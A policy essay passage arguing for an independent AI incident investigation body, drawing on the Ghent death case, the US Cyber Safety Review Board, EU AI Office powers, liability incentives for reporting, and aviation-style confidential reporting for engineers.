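The usual proposal for AI incidents is an independent body modelled on air accident investigators. After the death in Ghent, such a body might find that the system misunderstood the man's dialect and that an ambulance was free eight minutes away. It might also find that doctors can't tell whether the ambulance would have saved him. Publishing all three findings would let other cities correct the fault without accusing the Dublin company of killing him.

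The body would need the power to compel evidence and members whom a government can't easily remove. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported the following year that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board nevertheless found failures that mattered however the hackers got it, such as Microsoft keeping the key in use years after it should have retired it. But the board couldn't compel evidence, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies.

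The AI Office already has some of the necessary powers. Under the July 2026 regulation, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy data, question staff, and order the company to keep records and give access to its systems. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. But these powers cover only some systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model, and much of the evidence may be in the United States. The AI Office also investigates breaches of the AI Act and can fine companies for them, so staff are likely to speak less freely to its investigators.

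Expertise is harder to obtain than legal power, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them. After the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise went wrong, the institute and Anthropic both investigated and published useful findings. But neither was independent, because the institute had set up the exercise and Anthropic had trained the model. An independent body could borrow experts from AI companies, as long as it kept them from investigating their own employers' incidents or seeing rivals' trade secrets.

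It would also have to handle private data and security flaws. In the Ghent case, it could describe the fault without publishing the call recording. If it found a way to hack a widely used model, it should tell the developer first and publish the details after the flaw is fixed.

Fear of liability could still keep companies from reporting. Suppose a company learns of a death for which it could owe $10 million. If it reports the death, the family will certainly win. If it stays silent, there is a 20 percent chance that the family will find out and win anyway and the regulator will fine the company for its silence. Silence is cheaper on average unless the fine is more than $40 million.

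Suppose the family can't use the report in court, so reporting raises its chance of winning only to 30 percent. A fine of just over $5 million for not reporting would then make reporting cheaper for the company. The family would be better off than if the company had said nothing, though worse off than if the family could use the report. The protection should cover the report and what staff tell investigators, but not the logs. Otherwise a company could hide any damaging document from a court by attaching it to a report.

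Individual employees need protection too. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. An engineer who saw a near miss in which nobody broke a rule may not qualify under either law. American aviation has had a better arrangement since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. An AI scheme could offer engineers the same terms, but it would also need to bind their employers, since engineers may fear losing their jobs more than paying a fine.
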